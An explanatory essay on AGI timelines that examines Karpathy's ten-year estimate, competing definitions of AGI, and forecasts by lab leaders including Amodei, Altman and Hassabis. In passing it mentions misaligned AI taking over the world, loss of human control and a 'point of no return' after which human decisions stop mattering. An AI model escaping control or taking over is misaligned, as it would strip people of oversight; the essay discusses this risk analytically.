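# When will AGI arrive? Why ten years is both a bullish and a pessimistic estimate

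## What did "ten years to AGI" mean, and compared with whom?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the work people do, at least as well as they do it. Definitions differ, and the forecast date depends on which one the forecaster uses. People in the field call a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone a "timeline", and well-informed people's timelines differ widely. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) hosted two such people in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, in 2027. Ege Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come after 2040 as before it.

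Thirteen months earlier, in October 2025, Patel had interviewed Andrej Karpathy, who said that AGI was about a decade away. According to his website, Karpathy wrote a doctorate on neural networks, became a founding member of OpenAI in 2015, and from 2017 to 2022 was director of AI at Tesla, where he led the computer vision team for the Autopilot driving system. He knew the leading labs well, but by the time of the interview he no longer worked for one and was building an education company, Eureka Labs.

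### A decade of agents

The conversation began with the slogan "the year of agents", which people in the industry had applied to 2025. Karpathy thought "the decade of agents" was more accurate. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running code or operating a web browser, as well as answer questions. In the transcript, which Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy calls the early agents "extremely impressive" and says he uses two of them, Claude and Codex, every day, but he also says that they "just don't work".

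Those two remarks are consistent, given what he expected of an agent. He told Patel to think of it as an employee or an intern, and to ask when Patel would give it work that his own staff now does. The agents of 2025 fell short of that standard because they weren't intelligent enough, used computers poorly, and couldn't remember what someone had told them. He said fixing these problems would take about a decade.

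This is a demanding test. The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents, but a day later, in a link post also titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he noticed that Karpathy meant something different by "agents". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspected the same in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He thought ten years was "an eternity" to wait for useful agents but merely slow as a forecast of full AGI, so perhaps Karpathy would only count something as an agent if it were more or less an AGI already. That seems the best reading, because an AI that an employer would hire in place of a person, for whatever job came up, is close to what most people mean by AGI. It also explains how Karpathy could give the same ten-year estimate for agents and for AGI.

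### Where the ten years came from

Patel asked Karpathy why he had said a decade rather than one year or fifty. Karpathy relied on intuition rather than a model or trend line, citing about 15 years of hearing people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. He thought the remaining problems were tractable but difficult, and said, "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

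His account of those years partly explains the intuition. When he started, neural networks were a niche subject. The 2012 success of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, turned the whole field towards them. Around 2013 researchers began applying reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it when it succeeds, to Atari games. Karpathy regards this as a misstep that OpenAI also made in its early years. He wanted an agent that could do office work, so his project there tried to train one to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse.

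That failed too. His explanation is that an untrained network presses keys more or less at random, so it almost never earns a reward it can learn from. Computer-using agents became practical only when researchers could build them on large language models, which already contain a good deal of knowledge about the world. He concluded that people "kept trying to get the full thing too early", before some necessary layer was in place, and he thinks layers may still be missing.

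Karpathy's estimate deserves some weight, as the considered judgement of someone whose past mistakes were instructive. But Mowshowitz raises two objections to his method. Karpathy expects AI to keep changing at roughly the rate it has in the past. Mowshowitz thinks it "rather crazy" to expect the decade to 2035 to resemble the decade to 2025, given how much more money is going in and how much AI already helps with AI research. He also doubts the lesson about failed predictions. Reputable people have promised particular achievements that did not arrive on time, but progress since about 2018 has far outrun what most people expected, and someone who mainly remembers the broken promises will miss that. These objections show that the ten-year figure rests on an assumption about the pace of progress, though they don't show that the figure is wrong. Much of the disagreement over timelines is about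 that assumption.

### The arithmetic of "5-10X"

After the interview, Karpathy clarified on X that his timelines were "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with what people say at San Francisco AI house parties or on Twitter, but "still quite optimistic" compared with a growing number of AI deniers and sceptics. He also listed the work he saw remaining: integration, sensors and actuators to connect AI to the physical world, societal work, and safety and security.

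Karpathy did not say when the people at those parties expected AGI, but one can infer it. If ten years is five to ten times their estimate, they expected it in one to two years. Counting from October 2025, that means between late 2026 and late 2027, compared with about 2035 for his own estimate. Mowshowitz quoted Karpathy's sentence, told readers to "do the math", and concluded that the parties must be crazy.

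Some public predictions of the time fall in that range. *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Eva Roytburg, 2025) lists several for contrast. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk expected AGI in 2025 or 2026. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was talking about 2030, for AI that surpasses any human in any specialty. Karpathy's wait is only about twice as long as Altman's. Mowshowitz put expectations in his own corner of the internet at four to ten years, which would make Karpathy's wait between one and two and a half times as long. By his account, even the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, had moved to around 2029.

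These people were not all forecasting the same milestone, so the ratios are rough. Still, "5-10X" seems fair when compared with the most excited talk in one city, but exaggerated when compared with almost anyone else's predictions. Roytburg's article blurred this by reporting that Karpathy was five to ten times as pessimistic as "many public predictions", when Karpathy had named a much narrower group.

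A smaller problem is that the date implied by "ten years" depends on when someone says it. In October 2025 it meant 2035. Someone who repeats it a year later has moved the date to 2036, perhaps without noticing.

### What kind of number a timeline is

Careful forecasters spread their belief about when AGI will arrive over many years, with a little on each, and often report only the median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. When they say "2035", they hardly ever mean that AGI will arrive in that particular year. Someone with a median of 2035 puts half the probability before that date and half after it, and for some people the later half includes a chance that AGI never arrives.

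A median also doesn't show how wide the spread is. Two forecasters could both give a median of 2035, with one almost certain that AGI will come between 2032 and 2038, and the other giving it a 20% chance of arriving before 2029 and another 20% chance of taking until 2060 or later. A government deciding whether to prepare for AGI by 2028 would see little reason to do so from the first forecast, but good reason to start soon from the second.

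Erdil's median for full automation, for example, is 2040, but in the same debate he gave around a 20% chance to an "intelligence explosion", a burst of self-accelerating progress, producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The two figures concern different milestones, so they can't be plotted on a single curve, but a listener who remembered only "2040" would have badly underestimated the chance he gave to rapid progress this decade. Kokotajlo put the chance of the same explosion above 50%. According to Patel, the two agreed that this gap was not huge and that society needs a plan at either probability.

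Karpathy gave no probabilities with his ten-year estimate. "Average it out" suggests a central guess, so treating 2035 as roughly his median does little harm, but we don't know how wide a range of dates he considers plausible.

### Bullish for whom?

"Bullish" comes from the stock market, where a bull expects prices to rise. In talk about timelines it means expecting AGI soon, and "pessimistic" means expecting it late. Both words are relative, so a speaker needs to say whose views a forecast is being compared with. Karpathy could call the same forecast pessimistic and optimistic in a single sentence because he compared it with the views of two groups. That same month, the newsletter Understanding AI described two people at the far skeptical end of the range. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wanted companies to turn from general-purpose chatbots to narrow, specialised tools, and the writer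 Ed Zitron expected OpenAI to collapse within a few years. To skeptics like them, AGI by 2035 is a very confident forecast. Dan Schwarz, of the forecasting company FutureSearch, liked Karpathy's position because it belonged to neither camp.

The labels are also misleading because a pessimist here is someone who thinks AGI is far off, whether or not they would welcome it. Some of the people with the shortest timelines are among the most frightened. Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, found it strange that "AGI is one decade away" had become the anti-hype position, since a decade might well be too short a time to prepare. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, agrees that ten years is still not long, though it is longer than two to five.

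### The bubble that Karpathy did not predict

Much of the press, though, took the interview as pessimistic about AI. Roytburg's article in Fortune ran under a headline asking whether Karpathy had just popped the AI bubble, and quoted Prithvir Jhaveri, who runs a company that aggregates prediction markets: "If this Karpathy interview doesn't pop the AI bubble, nothing will." A day earlier, Jessica Coacci's *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (2025) had presented the same interview to readers worried about their jobs, under a headline saying it would be a decade before agents "even work". The timing encouraged this reading, because the audience already had doubts and an OpenAI founder now seemed to share them. As 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* recounts, very short timelines had become popular across the AI world early that year, then lengthened again in the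 second half.

The bubble reading had some basis, since Karpathy did say that the industry was over-predicting and that the need to raise money encouraged it. Anyone who had invested on the assumption of AGI by 2027 had reason to listen. But according to Mowshowitz's notes, the most quoted line, in which he says the industry is pretending that something is amazing when "it's slop", was about "vibe coding", his own term for letting a model write software from instructions in plain English. He had just written nanochat, a compact ChatGPT clone of about 8,000 lines, and had found the models little help with it. Where he had built his own version of a standard component, they kept trying to put the standard one back. His complaint was about how models handle unusual code, judged by a programmer with high standards, and is weak evidence of what AI companies are worth.

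Asked about the boom in data centres, he said nearly the opposite of what the headlines implied. He did not know that there was overbuilding, he answered, and "we're going to be able to gobble up what is being built." His reply on X again addressed the reference group, writing that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI". In a bubble, prices run ahead of what a business will earn. A technology that takes ten years to match human workers could earn a great deal before then, or could still ruin investors who paid too much, so the date alone does not show whether there is a bubble. He told Patel that he simply wanted expectations to be "properly calibrated", partly because mistaken ones could have geopolitical consequences.

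### What Karpathy has said since

Karpathy had found agents of little use on nanochat in the autumn, but by December 2025 he was calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes this as a complete reversal within two months. In March 2026 Karpathy told the *No Priors* podcast that he used to write about 80% of his code and leave the rest to an agent, but that the proportions had flipped in December and he had hardly typed a line since (Fortune, 2026).

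"Complete reversal" fairly describes the change in his view of coding agents, but its implications for AGI are less clear. Software is one kind of work, and the test he had set was an employee who could be trusted with whatever an employer needed. He could have changed his mind about programming and kept his date, or moved the date without saying so.

In May 2026 he went back to a lab. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that he was joining Anthropic's pre-training team, which carries out the large training runs that give Claude models their core knowledge, and would help start a group using Claude to speed up pre-training research. He had told Patel in October that he was not sure he could improve on what the labs were doing, but he now expected the next few years at the frontier to be "especially formative". None of these later statements gives a new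 date for AGI, so the decade he named in October 2025, before he changed his mind about agents, is still his estimate on record.

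## What exactly is supposed to arrive?

Part of the disagreement over Karpathy's ten-year estimate was about what counts as AGI. In *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, Miessler replied that such debates usually depend on definitions. He expects AGI within a few years, but wants the definition to centre on AI replacing human knowledge workers, which is narrower than what Karpathy had in mind.

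Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gives a rough measure of how much the definition of AGI affects its expected arrival date, because it runs two versions of the question. In October 2025, its users expected "weakly general" AI in August 2027. On the stricter question, Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), their estimate was October 2033. Both estimates come from the same site at the same time, and probably from much the same users, so most of the six-year gap must come from the criteria.

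### Does it have to work with its hands?

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't specify a price or a level of reliability, doesn't require that anyone use the system, and doesn't exempt physical work. According to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, the charter dates from 2018, and a definition from 1997 already covered essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new company principles that put less weight on AGI than the charter did.

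Karpathy defines AGI as a system that can do *any* economically valuable task at human level or better, a definition he remembers from OpenAI's early days and says he has kept ever since. This is much stricter than "most". He told Patel that people always start by excluding physical work, which he called "a pretty major concession". He guessed that only 10% to 20% of the economy is pure knowledge work that someone could do from home. That work is still worth trillions of dollars in the United States alone, but if his guess is roughly right, an AI that did all of it perfectly would meet neither the charter's "most" nor his own "any".

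It isn't clear whether Karpathy's ten-year estimate covers physical work. The intern he described to Patel works at a computer, but the list of remaining work he later posted on X included sensors and actuators. Someone who doesn't expect useful robots until 2045 could agree with everything he said about software and still reject his estimate.

Barnett's question on Metaculus includes physical work, but only just. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, gives the criteria in full. A single unified system must be able to:

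- pass a two-hour Turing test using text, images and audio, in which the judges ask hard questions and try to unmask the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, once someone has given it a suitable robot body;
- average at least 90% on a large question-and-answer test that spans many fields;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming test with its first answer.

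Manifold's copy has an older wording of the question-and-answer condition, which required 75% in every subject as well as an average score. The March 2026 version, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, requires only the average score, so the milestone became slightly easier while people were forecasting it.

A system has to pass the Turing test and assemble the model car only once each, so it doesn't have to be reliable at either. Cost and commercial release don't matter. Either a credible statement from the developers or a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts can settle the question. The car requirement probably pushes the date back furthest, since the "weakly general" question involves no robot. It is an odd test of AGI, because a machine could pass it by building one toy car and still be useless for repairing real ones.

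### How good, at how much, and at what price?

Most other definitions don't require a body, and they differ over how good the AI has to be. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires it to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. These scores measure ability, so they don't show how long the remaining 43 points will take. The definition doesn't consider an AI's price or use.

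Dario Amodei sets a far higher bar. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, repeats his earlier definition of "powerful AI", a term he uses in place of AGI. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It has every interface available to a remote worker and uses them more skillfully than the most capable humans. It can work independently on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

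That in effect requires reliability, though Amodei gives no error rate. He also gives no price, and a system could meet all his criteria before anyone outside the company had used it. The hardest criterion is surely outperforming the best people at everything that can be done on a computer. Yet Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive in as little as one or two years, sooner than many people expect much weaker systems, so a demanding definition doesn't always come with a late forecast.

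The definition with the most economic criteria comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the conditions. The AI must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform an employee at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, so later improvements by workers don't raise the standard. Running the AI must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of them will agree that these conditions have been met.

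The word "every" probably delays this milestone the most. An AI that outclassed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fall short if it were a mediocre air traffic controller. The definition sets no separate success rate for a given task and doesn't require anyone to have adopted the AI. A footnote describes the same milestone differently, as a commercial system that beats *top* human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. That version requires higher quality on a narrower range of tasks, and it omits the price limit.

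### Milestones inside an AI company

AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, says it has "basically" abandoned the term AGI. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead uses narrower milestones, three of which form a progression.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the arrival of an **Automated Coder** (AC) as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's model, the AI may use 5% of the company's computing power, and must get as much coding done without people as people would without AI. This tests whether the AI is worth as much as the engineers, so a company with an AC might still be much better off keeping both. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog called the layoff wording ambiguous, with some reason, since it doesn't specify,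 for instance, whether researchers who also write code could keep doing so.

A **Superhuman AI Researcher** (SAR) must also match the company's best researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. It gets another 1% of the computing power for this. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a plainer version, in which the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

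**Top-Expert-Dominating AI** (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. As a working test, it must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. It need not do all these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half the country's AI computing power, which loosely limits its cost.

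None of the three milestones involves physical work, a public release or actual use. "Fully automate" implies considerable reliability, and TED-AI is so distant from AC because of the breadth of the work it covers.

TED-AI is defined much like LEAP's AGI. Yet in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's median expert had said 2050 that spring, assuming AGI arrived this century. LEAP's requirements of a released product, a price limit and no occupation left out might account for several years of the gap, but they seem unlikely to account for more than twenty. Six months of news may explain some of the difference, and the rest is disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

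That disagreement also affects how much the choice of milestone matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects a company with a SAR to use it to build better AI and so reach TED-AI quickly. If he is right, the choice moves the date only a little. Someone who expects no such acceleration could put years or decades between the two milestones, so definitions matter most to people with long timelines.

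### The systems of December 2026 against four definitions

| Definition | Met | Not met | Cannot be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Settling open mathematical problems; writing large programs; working alone for hours on well-specified software tasks | Exceeding the best people at everything a remote worker does; handling weeks of messy work alone | Whether its novels are "extremely good"; millions of copies at 10–100 times human speed |
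| LEAP's AGI | Commercially available | Beating the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | The price limit, since nobody can cost work that AI cannot yet do |
| Barnett's question on Metaculus | 90% average on the question-and-answer test | Assembling the model car (no accepted demonstration) | The Turing test, which someone would have to stage; the APPS score, which labs seldom publish now |
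| AI Futures Project's ladder | None for certain | SAR; TED-AI | AC, which depends on a choice no company has had to make |

The "met" column would have been much shorter a year earlier. Wiblin reported that by July 2026 the best models often completed software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and that an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had reached a similar conclusion about very large programming jobs whose results are easy to check.

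The failures are mostly of breadth and reliability. Wiblin describes experiments in which AI managers struggled with the complicated work of running a real café and shop. He also cites a METR rule of thumb that, on software tasks where models average a 50% success rate, they complete about a third of the tasks every time, a third some of the time, and a third never. Retrying helps with the second group, but an employer who has dismissed the human staff has nobody to do the tasks in the third.

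One reason to think SAR and TED-AI haven't arrived is that Lifland and colleagues, who have some of the shortest timelines, still described both as future developments in November. That conclusion is less secure than the one about LEAP's AGI, because outsiders can't test models that a lab hasn't released. Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, which is some evidence that AC has arrived, but a company could have AI write nearly all its code and still need engineers to decide what the AI should write.

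### Four dates for one system

Suppose a lab finishes training a system in March that satisfies every item on Amodei's list. By his definition, powerful AI arrives in March, but for LEAP's panel the system doesn't count until the lab sells it. Labs can deliberately delay that sale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, and it put a model of the same class on general sale in June.

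Wide use would come at yet another date. Karpathy gives the example of radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, had predicted that it would stop being a human job. Computer vision became very good at recognising what radiologists look for, yet the profession grew, because the job also involves patients and a lot of messy context. Karpathy considers call centres far easier to automate, but even there he expects AI to handle about 80% of the work at first, while people do the rest and supervise.

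Economic change could come before AGI. LEAP's experts gave, on average, a 70% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity did. Their median date for AGI was ten years later. AI well short of AGI could have that effect if enough people used it. Karpathy, on the other hand, expects AGI to blend into the roughly 2% growth that economies already have, so someone watching only that figure might never notice it arrive. Revenue is also hard to use as a measure because, as the AI Futures Project points out, nobody knows how much of it would count as AGI.

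Which date matters depends on why one is asking. The date AI is put to use matters most to a worker worried about redundancy. Mowshowitz, who is worried about losing control of AI, also considers when humans will no longer be involved in AI research, and when we will reach a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Both could happen while the system is still inside a lab and the economy looks normal.

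### A forecast that nobody can mark

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, came out on 8 October with nine forecasts for the coming year, listed in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). Eight describe an event that somebody could more or less check, while the ninth reads, in full, "AGI 2027." One of the eight is that an AI agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks after working for customers for a month, with no change to the underlying model.

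The report publicly grades its old forecasts, and by its own count 33 of the 69 graded since 2018 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. Clear conditions make this grading possible. When the report predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of online sales from AI agents' purchases, the graders looked for that figure, didn't find it and recorded a miss. Vaguer forecasts have been harder to grade. The graders gave half marks to a forecast that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery, because people didn't broadly agree on how significant the candidates were. They also admitted that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate" a 2018 forecast about deep learning.

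The forecast "AGI 2027" leaves AGI undefined. METR describes a 2023 Google DeepMind scale on which ChatGPT and Gemini already count as "Emerging AGI", and by that standard AGI had arrived before the forecast was made. By Karpathy's standard, if physical work is included, the forecast will almost certainly be wrong. It also doesn't specify whether the system must be on sale by then or merely exist. Whoever grades the forecast will have to choose a definition after seeing what happened in 2027, and that choice can determine whether the forecast counts as correct.

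## What do people inside the AI labs expect, and why?

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has talked for years about how soon very powerful AI will arrive, but he keeps changing the milestone. In September 2024, he wrote on his personal site that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and four thousand is September 2035. The later date is close to Karpathy's, though Altman meant a stronger kind of AI and only called it possible.

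Nine months later, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the "takeoff has started". He said that agents were doing real cognitive work in 2025, that systems that could work out new insights would probably come in 2026, and that robots that could do tasks in the real world might come in 2027. In July 2026 he claimed that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves too fast for people to understand or control. But in December he said on a podcast that humanity was "on the eve" of it. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, points out that the term has no agreed threshold, which may explain why the two statements differ.

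At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). That same week, Altman had told a podcast that AGI was "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hermes, 2026, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*).

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has kept his forecast much steadier. At Davos in January 2025 he said that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything in two or three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. That March, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners and able to do any remote work were two, three or maybe four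 years off. He put his confidence at 70% or 80%, and acknowledged that people might spend the next ten years laughing at him. By January 2026 he was saying that powerful AI could come in as little as one or two years, which implies roughly the same date as his forecast a year earlier.

Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind for 15 years, has usually given later dates than either of them. At Davos in January 2026, he called Elon Musk's talk of a singularity "very premature" and expected AI to take much longer to displace jobs than the five years Amodei had forecast, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026).

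His own estimates then shortened quickly. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, he thought in April 2026 that AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take a year, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three. Between June and October, The AI Corner, a newsletter, reported that he gave about even odds of AGI by 2030, and that he had moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chair. The middle of his range moved from about June 2030 to about April 2029 over the same months, so he did change his mind. His earlier estimates are less clear, since Kanchwala notes that other outlets cite different figures for early 2026.

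Here are the main statements converted into calendar dates:

| When | Who | What would arrive | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence, as a possibility | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2025 | Amodei | AI better than almost everyone at almost everything | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| March 2025 | Amodei | Nobel-level AI that can do any remote work | March 2027 to March 2029 |
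| By October 2025 | Altman | AI that surpasses any human in any specialty | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Amodei | "Powerful AI" | January 2027 to January 2028, at the earliest |
| June 2026 | Hassabis | AI with every human cognitive ability | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| September 2026 | Brockman | AGI, with no definition given | Already here |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | AI with every human cognitive ability | October 2028 to October 2029 |

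Hassabis may give later dates partly because his definition of AGI is more demanding. He has proposed the Einstein Test, which is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. That is a much higher bar than Karpathy's intern. But Amodei's bar is also very high, so definitions can't explain the whole difference. Musk, whose company xAI also builds large models, gave the earliest date of all. He forecast AGI in 2025 or 2026, and only weeks of that period remain.

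### "90 percent of the code"

Most of these forecasts can't be scored yet, but one of Amodei's can. On 10 March 2025, in the same talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He was clearly less sure of his next prediction, that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. The deadlines were 10 September 2025 and March 2026.

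He immediately added that a programmer would still have to specify what the software should do, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to other people's code, and judge whether the result was secure. As long as people had to do those parts, he expected AI to make them more productive. He did not forecast that 90% of programmers would become redundant.

But he never said whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean "all the code produced", and so did The Information when it returned to the prediction that September. On this reading he was badly wrong. AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months*, published when the year was up, compared the prediction with Google's figure of about 25% and Microsoft's of roughly 30%. Neither figure is a good test, because Google's dates from late 2024, before Amodei had spoken, and Microsoft's from the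 middle of 2025, before his six months had run out. Still, a jump from 30% to 90% across the industry in a few months would have been hard to miss.

A more charitable reading is that Amodei meant Anthropic. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Journalists mostly reported that answer, but when Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true of many teams, "not uniformly".

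Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concludes, from his public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff, that AI had written about half the lines that Anthropic's engineers merged into the company's shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The overall share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one includes scripts that are run once and thrown away, but few people have those in mind when they ask how much code an engineer has written.

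The author also estimated how wrong Amodei was. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months, and perhaps a 65% chance of getting there within six. The author had expected Amodei to miss the six-month deadline, and estimated beating him by a little over one "bit". A one-bit lead means having given twice as much probability to what actually happened. Amodei's implied chance of missing the deadline was 35%, so the author must have put it at somewhat over 70%. Amodei clearly lost, but not by a humiliating margin. The author guessed that reaching 90% would take nine to fifteen months from the date of the prediction.

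Ten months after the prediction, Boris Cherny, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. Fortune (2026) reports that he had not made even a small edit by hand for over two months, and that he had submitted 22 changes the day before and 27 the day before that, all written by Claude. If he was right about the company, the prediction came true at Anthropic about four months late. However, Anthropic's own figure is 80%. The two figures may measure different things, but by Anthropic's figure the company had still not reached 90%.

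Amodei's prediction therefore failed if it covered all the world's code, but was arguably roughly right, if a bit early, for Anthropic's. The Redwood author guessed that having AI write 90% of code would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of code that hardly matters. A reader of the post objected that good companies check what they merge, and expected at least a fourfold gain. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei made a more ambitious prediction, saying that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineers' work, a window that ends next month.

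### What insiders can see

People at the labs may expect AGI soon because they know more than outsiders. They use models the public hasn't seen, and they can watch how much work those models do. If this is the main reason, they should be good at predicting the next year or so, and people at different labs should give similar dates, since they see broadly similar things.

Some evidence supports this. Altman's expectation that AI would produce new insights in 2026 has held up well. In *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) interviewed an OpenAI researcher a week after the company announced that it had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics. An unreleased model solved it by running as 10,000 agents for 88 hours and processing 130 billion tokens, the fragments of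 words that language models read and write. Patel calculated that a person thinking full-time would need about 4,000 years to get through as much.

Brown's work suggests that the labs' head start can be longer than the few months they have with a model before it goes on sale. He explained that models do better the longer they think, and that a lab can have many agents think at once instead of waiting years for an answer. Patel said this lets a lab see roughly what ordinary models will be able to do a few years later, by using enormous amounts of computing power on today's model. People who have seen those results have a good reason to expect more, and customers can't easily repeat the experiment.

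Access to unreleased models doesn't by itself explain Amodei's early dates, since Hassabis has such access too and his dates are later. Nor does having access to data mean that anyone has looked at it carefully. In September 2025 Amodei put the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude at "70, 80, 90%", a very loose estimate given that he could have asked for the figure. Redwood's outsider seems to have come closer to the true share. Karpathy's change of mind about coding agents also counts against secret knowledge as the explanation, because he was outside the labs at the time and was using tools that anyone could buy.

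### What they have to sell

Cynics offer the simpler explanation that saying AGI is near helps AI companies raise enormous sums of money and recruit scarce researchers. TechSpot noted that OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion when Altman wrote about "a few thousand days". Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era at a press briefing for a new product. By then, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft no longer attached contractual consequences to AGI, which Brockman instead called a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took Brockman to be using AGI as a marketing term and saw no downside for the company.

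Timing is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because these companies are nearly always raising money or launching something. An insider's response to a failed prediction is better evidence. Amodei stood to gain from seeming to have been right about the code and from AI seeming to move fast, and his first answer to Benioff erred in that direction. The Redwood author was bothered more by that answer than by the overconfident forecast, and worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if powerful AI failed to arrive by early 2027.

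Money doesn't fully explain these short timelines, because some people with nothing to sell give similar dates. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and has no AI company to raise money for, yet he expects superintelligence in 2027, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project are nearly as bullish. The Redwood author gives a later date, with a median of early 2032 for full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company, but also considered a date before 2029 plausible. That median is several years later than Amodei's date and is for a narrower milestone, even though the author takes the technology seriously enough to see about a 20% chance of misaligned AI taking over the world within ten years.

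Hassabis fits the money explanation at first, because Google can fund its research from advertising and has less need to excite investors, but that explanation doesn't easily account for how much his date moved in 2026. A cynic could still find a financial motive, since Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, raised $2.1 billion that May. Money alone doesn't easily explain Altman's December interview either. He said he wasn't very confident that AI could be left to improve itself without harming people, and he wanted limits on how fast and how far that went. This could be read as boasting about the product, but a company that only wanted to sell more of it would be unlikely to ask governments to hold it back.

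### Who joins, and what they work on

People end up at AI labs partly because of what they already believe about AI. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 and 2020 he and some colleagues at OpenAI were among the first to accept the scaling hypothesis, the idea that fairly simple algorithms get better at all kinds of mental tasks with more data and computing power. The models they were measuring cost between $1,000 and $10,000 to train, and many people inside and outside OpenAI doubted the trend would continue. The believers left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic.

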